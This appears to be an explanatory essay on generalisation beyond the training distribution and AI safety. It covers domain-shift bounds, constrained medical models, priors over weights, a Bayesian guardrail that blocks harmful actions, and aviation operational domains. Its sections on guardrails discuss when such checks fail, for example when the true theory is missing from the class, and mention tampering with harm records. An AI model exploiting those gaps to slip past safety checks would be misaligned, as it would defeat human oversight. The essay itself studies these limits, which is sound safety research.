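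Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that language models with different seeds agree more reliably about frequent words than about rare ones. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers therefore need stronger evidence before claiming that one medical imaging model is better than another.

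Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates. Their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. Median accuracy on new examples of these two types was 89%. When a problem mixed cities from both groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, depending on the seed. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss would have helped little, since only 2 of the best 27 exceeded 30% on the mixed problems.

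In another version of the experiment, Yang and Park built the cities' true coordinates into the network, which raised its accuracy on mixed problems from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the network still learned the training task, but its accuracy on mixed problems stayed at 17%. The built-in knowledge helped with problems that the training data did not resolve, but only when that knowledge was correct.

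Restrictions can do the same for medical models. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict ten-year survival. A neural network and a set of boosted trees both predicted that survival sometimes improves as the cancer stage gets worse, and their curves had very different shapes. The researchers asked clinicians which inputs should affect the prediction in only one direction, then restricted the boosted trees accordingly. This corrected the curves without reducing performance. Test accuracy should hardly change if a restriction removes only functions that the data cannot distinguish from better ones. An unchanged score can therefore accompany either a useful restriction or a harmful one, such as the restriction that removes rule B.

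### A bound for a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extend the generalisation bound to the case where a model learns from one population, the source, and then serves another, the target. For yes-or-no predictions and a class H of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in the class satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√((2d · ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′) + λ.

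The left side is the error rate in the target population, and ε_S(h) is the error rate in the source population. The term d̂ is an estimate of the divergence between the two populations, based on m′ unlabelled records from each. The true divergence is twice the largest difference between the populations in how often a pair of functions from the class disagrees. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from a sample. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single function in the class can reach.

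The proof compares h with h*, the function that reaches λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target patients on whom the two disagree. That share is at most the share of source patients on whom they disagree plus half the divergence. The two functions can disagree on a source patient only if at least one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most the sum of their source error rates.

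| Term | Effect of making the class smaller | Requires labels from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Source error, ε_S(h) | Can rise or fall | No |
| Divergence | Never rises | No |
| Sampling term | Never rises | No |
| Best combined error, λ | Never falls | Yes |

The sampling term is large for realistic classes. With 10,000 unlabelled records from each population, it is 0.76 for the linear model with 17 measurements and 1.06 after adding their squares. The hidden term, λ, matters more for safety. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes a small λ as an assumption that some function in the class does well on both populations, but nobody can check this assumption using unlabelled data.

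Suppose the hospital with the two alarm rules starts to receive patients from mountain rescues, and 20% of its new patients have a temperature below 36°C. All of these cold patients need the alarm. The table leaves out the sampling term.

| Class | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rule A only | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
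| Rule B only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both rules in the class, the hospital can see from the divergence that they disagree about many of its new patients. If the class contains only rule A, every quantity the hospital can measure is zero, and the whole error is in λ. A smaller class can therefore make a change of population look harmless by excluding the functions that would reveal the disagreement.

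*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by separating the inputs that occur in both the source and target populations from those that occur only in the target. Low error on the source limits the error on the shared inputs. Without assumptions about the model class and the correct labels, the bound has to count every target-only input as an error.

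Some designers deliberately reduce the divergence by making a network use only features that have the same distribution in both populations. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, but the model still fails on the target. One reason is that if the features have the same distribution in two hospitals, the model predicts death for the same share of patients in both. If 13% of patients die in one hospital and 40% in the other, its two error rates must add up to at least 27 percentage points. According to *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), matching the features more closely raises this minimum.

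Labelled cases from the new population are the most direct remedy. If the hospital tests one finished rule on 1,000 of its new patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal rule A's error of about 20%. But this only works if the hospital can collect such cases before the rule harms anyone.

### Learning moral judgements

The forum post *Structural Risk Minimization* applies the finite-class bound directly to AI safety. It describes a hypothetical agent that learns from moral problems labelled with the correct decisions, then chooses a policy, a function that selects an action in each situation. The bound limits the expected rate of wrong actions. The post argues from this that designers can reduce risk by limiting the number of policies the agent considers. It proposes ordering policies as computer programs and penalising later ones.

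The calculation is valid under its assumptions. With 10,000 moral problems and all programs of up to 1,000 bits, the complexity term is about 0.19. Its main weakness, acknowledged in the post, is the assumption of one fixed distribution of moral problems. An agent with new abilities would face decisions that nobody thought to include in its training set. The bound also gives every mistake the same weight, so a rude reply would count as much as a killing.

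A commenter suggests using a statistical test to compare the new problems with the training problems, and asking a person for fresh labels if they differ. This is sensible, but the test could easily miss a rare kind of problem. If one problem in 1,000 is of a new and dangerous kind, a sample of 1,000 problems has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The agent would also have to wait for the test result before acting on the problems in the sample.

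### Which restrictions a prior can express

If the data cannot exclude dangerous behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, designers might try to exclude it through a prior over the model's weights. *The Off-Support Barrier* (Watanabe, 2026) argues that this works for restrictions with a geometric form in the weights, such as symmetry, low rank and monotonicity, but not for what the paper calls semantic constraints, which would include "do no harm".

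Two models, like rules A and B, can agree wherever the training distribution has support and differ elsewhere. Both then fit the training data equally well, so the architecture and the training distribution together do not determine whether the resulting model is safe. This argument holds only if the model class contains such a pair. In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no readings, the records cover 600 of the 1,024 kinds of patient, so a model with a separate weight for each kind has 424 weights that the data do not determine. A model that uses only the number of abnormal readings has 11 weights, and the data determine all of them if the records include every number from 0 to 10. With this restriction, the data also determine the model's answers for unfamiliar kinds of patient, and those answers will be right if only the number of abnormal readings matters.

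Watanabe then uses singular learning theory, which studies models where many weight settings give the same function. As data accumulate, the probability that a region of weights receives depends mainly on the geometry of the best-fitting weight settings there. A smooth prior that is positive everywhere has little influence in the long run, but one that falls to zero along a forbidden set of weight settings has a lasting effect. In the simplest case, if the prior near that set is proportional to the squared distance from it, the neighbourhood's probability is reduced by a further factor of about n, the number of examples.

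The result about smooth priors does not apply to the pairs of rules that start the argument. If the prior makes rule B 99 times as probable as rule A, it will still be 99 times as probable after a million records, because every record fits both rules equally well. A preference for one rule weakens only when the data fit the other rule better, as with the misleading coma scores. The prior therefore has the most influence where there are no data, but designers lack a way to decide which functions should get high prior probability. Watanabe also notes that a prior that separates safe models from unsafe ones already contains the definition of safety.

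Reweighting the training examples can affect safety on unfamiliar inputs, contrary to Watanabe's further conclusion that only new kinds of example can. Reweighting leaves both rules possible, but it can change which function training selects. If a straight line has to fit a U-shaped risk, giving more weight to cool patients tilts the line and changes its predictions for patients colder than any in the records.

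The claim that semantic constraints lack a usable geometric form rests on plausibility, and Watanabe leaves a concrete example as an open problem. The claim is false for some constraints, such as the requirement that a ReLU network's output never exceed zero over a given range of inputs, which Watanabe uses as a formal example of a safety condition. The Tarski-Seidenberg theorem implies that a finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities in the weights describes exactly which networks meet this requirement. Checking whether a network meets it is NP-hard and can be very slow. The larger difficulty with "do no harm" is that nobody can list the inputs and outputs it covers.

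Watanabe cites Rice's theorem, which implies that when program size is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave in a forbidden way. Designers can do without such an algorithm if they restrict the system to a class that contains only safe functions, even if the class leaves some safe functions out. A monotonic network, for example, can represent only functions in which a coma score's effect has the right direction. A low-rank constraint is easy to enforce, but it still allowed rank-1 adapters to produce broadly harmful models.

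### When the class omits the truth

A cautious system could keep both rules A and B, rather than choose between them, and sound the alarm if either one does. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a bound on the probability of harm. The system uses a countable set of theories, each of which gives probabilities for the observations and for the harm that an action would cause. It starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates the weights as data arrive. A guardrail then blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm.

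A theory counts as plausible if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories with higher weights. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from a plausible theory. This holds because the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

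| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.99% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99% |

The weighted average chance of harm is only 0.8%. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005. At α = 0.004, the first three theories are plausible, so the guardrail uses the estimate of 60% and blocks the action. This guarantee does not require independent observations or a fixed distribution, provided the true theory describes how the distribution changes.

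The size of the class still matters. If the prior spreads its weight equally over 2^20 theories, α must be below 0.00000005. With α that small, more theories count as plausible, including theory 4, so the guardrail blocks more actions. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine that explodes when a reward is too high. With 1,024 possible theories, a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

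The guarantee also depends on the true theory having some prior weight. The slot machine experiment did not test this condition, because the true theory always had some weight. The earlier temperature example shows what happens when it has none. If no theory in the class allows risk to fall as temperature rises, the weights will concentrate on the closest fit, which gives cold patients a risk of 11.2% instead of the true 30%. A guardrail with a threshold of 20% would eventually let these patients through. Using the most cautious theory left in the set would not prevent this, because it would also underestimate their risk.

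*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about this bound, argues that checking the assumption is as hard as the original problem, because confirming that the class includes an adequate theory of the world would require the knowledge that the guarantee was meant to replace. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since including the true theory is easier than identifying it. Designers could include every theory that a computer program can express. But the true theory might then have a tiny prior weight, and nobody could compute the updated weights exactly. Enlarging the class therefore makes the assumption more plausible but the guardrail less useful.

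Collecting more data does not always show which of two theories is right. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct. If the plausibility threshold α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and can treat tampering with the records as harm, provided the first theory does.

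*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. Under several assumptions, the paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. However, it judges danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities given the data and the prior, and leaves open whether those probabilities would reflect the relevant hazards.

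### Declaring where a system may operate

Aviation regulators deal with unfamiliar inputs partly by restricting where a system may operate. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean published a study of how to certify neural networks, using a system that finds runways for landing aircraft. The study discusses generalisation bounds as one source of evidence. In later guidance, EASA asks developers to quantify how well a model generalises and to define its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant for. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

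A declared domain makes the assumption behind the bound explicit, and a monitor can return control to the pilot when conditions fall outside it. But the data may not cover every combination of the permitted conditions. If a developer specifies ten conditions, such as visibility and the sun's angle, and divides each into five levels, there are almost 9.8 million combinations. A million test images would leave at least 89% of them without an example. The bound can still hold for average error if the images reflect how often each combination occurs in flight. For a combination with no examples, the network's output again depends on the bias built into it.
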